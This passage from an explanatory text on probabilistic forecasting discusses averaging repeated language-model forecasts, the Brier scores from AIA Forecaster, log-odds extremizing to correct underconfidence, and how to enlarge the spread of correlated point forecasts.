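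They found that many of AIFS ENS's upper-atmosphere forecasts had too much spread. This is probably because AIFS ENS starts from the same altered initial conditions as the physical ensemble, whose errors are larger. ECMWF put a second version of AIFS ENS into operation on 12 May 2026.

### Asking a language model the same question ten times

A language model can sample either outcomes or probabilities. If a forecaster asks it to write one possible weather report for tomorrow, one run might give a wind speed of 16 km/h and the next 12. These are valid draws if the model produces each speed about as often as it occurs. If the forecaster asks for the probability of a storm, the runs might give 68% and 71%, which are estimates of a probability rather than possible outcomes. Asking for a single best guess of the wind speed gives a point forecast, not a draw.

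A model that reasons before it answers may find different evidence or follow a different argument each time. Let $r_i$ be the reasoning in run $i$ and $q(r_i)$ the probability that it leads to. The average converges to an average over all the reasoning the model might produce:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} q(r_i) \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_r q(r)\,P(r).$$

This resembles averaging conditional means over the possible values of a missing wind reading. But $P(r)$ is how often the model produces the argument $r$, which may be only weakly related to how likely the argument is to be right.

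Suppose ten runs give the probability of a storm as 68%, 71%, 70%, 69%, 72%, 70%, 73%, 67%, 70% and 70%. They average 70%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. If the average is right, there is still a 30% chance of no storm, however closely the runs agree. With a storm counted as 1 and no storm as 0, the outcome has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 0.46$, or 46 percentage points, about 26 times that of the ten estimates.

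If the ten answers had ranged from 40% to 100% with the same average, the combined forecast would still be 70%. The spread shows how much a single run depends on luck, which is a reason to average several runs.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested this with a system that searches the news and estimates the probabilities of future events. These are its Brier scores on one set of questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark, where lower is better:

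| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |
| A language model reads all ten and gives a new forecast | 0.1168 |
| A language model also searches for facts to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Mean of ten runs, moved away from 50% | 0.1076 |

The mean and the median scored almost the same. The gap between them is less than an eighth of the gap between the paper's two estimates of the score for a single run, 0.1182 and 0.1199. Having the language model read the ten forecasts and write a new one did worse than simple averaging because the model gave too much weight to outliers.

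The scores also show that averaging more than ten runs would help little. If the runs are independent given the question, averaging ten removes nine tenths of the variance between them, so the improvement of 0.0042 implies a variance of about 0.0047, or a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. Infinitely many runs would lower the score only to about 0.1135. Alur and colleagues similarly found a sharp improvement from one run to five and a modest one from five to fifteen on a larger set of 1,610 prediction-market questions.

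Sampling yes-or-no outcomes would take many more runs than sampling stated probabilities. When the true probability is 70%, each sampled outcome has a variance of 0.21. Averaging about 45 of them would estimate the probability as precisely as one stated probability with a variance of 0.0047, assuming both have the same average.

Averaging leaves mostly the errors that the runs share. Alur and colleagues found that language models give probabilities too close to 50%, perhaps because they are trained on human feedback. An event with a true probability of 85% might get a forecast of 60%. Averaging cannot correct this, but multiplying the log-odds of the average by a fixed number can. They used $\sqrt{3}$, a value from earlier research, which turns 70% into 81%. The correction improved the score by 0.0064, more than averaging ten runs did.

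Missing information also causes errors that all the runs share, and repeating the question cannot supply the missing news. On 64 prediction markets that were still open when the system made its forecasts, it scored 0.100 with news search and 0.361 without. A forecaster who always said 50% would have scored 0.25. The sample is small, but the difference is large.

### The spread of guesses and the spread of outcomes

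If the forecaster asks for a wind speed instead of a probability, the spread of the answers can understate the uncertainty of the forecast. *Assessing Uncertainty from Point Forecasts*, a paper in *Management Science*, calculates how much to enlarge the spread of a group of point forecasts to match the predictive distribution. The amount depends on the number of forecasts and the correlation between them, and ignoring the correlation can make the predictive distribution unrealistically narrow.

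A simple version of the calculation assumes that each guess misses the outcome by an error with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and that any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The part of the error that all the guesses share cancels when they are compared with each other, so the variance between them, $s^2$, averages only $\tau^2(1-\rho)$. The error of their mean still contains the shared part, and its variance is $\tau^2\left(\rho + (1-\rho)/L\right)$. Dividing one by the other gives

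$$\frac{\text{variance of the outcome around the mean guess}}{\text{average } s^2} = \frac{1}{L} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

The table applies this to ten guesses with a standard deviation of 0.5 km/h.

| Correlation between errors | Multiply the spread by | Standard deviation of the forecast (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

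The errors of valid draws from the predictive distribution have a correlation of 0.5, because each error combines the draw's own noise with the noise in the outcome, which has the same variance and is shared by all the draws. The ratio is then $1 + 1/L$, the same factor as for the squared error of an average of draws. The errors of guesses from repeated runs of one language model probably have a much higher correlation, because the model leaves out the noise in the outcome and makes many of the same mistakes each time.

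A forecaster cannot estimate the correlation between ten guesses from the guesses alone, because an error they all share does not affect the differences between them. The forecaster has to use past questions instead. If the average guess had a mean squared error of 4.8 on those questions and the variance between guesses averaged 0.25, the forecaster needs to multiply the variance by about 19. The *Management Science* paper finds that enlarging the spread in this way raises expected profit for a shop deciding how much stock to order, a problem like the bakery's.
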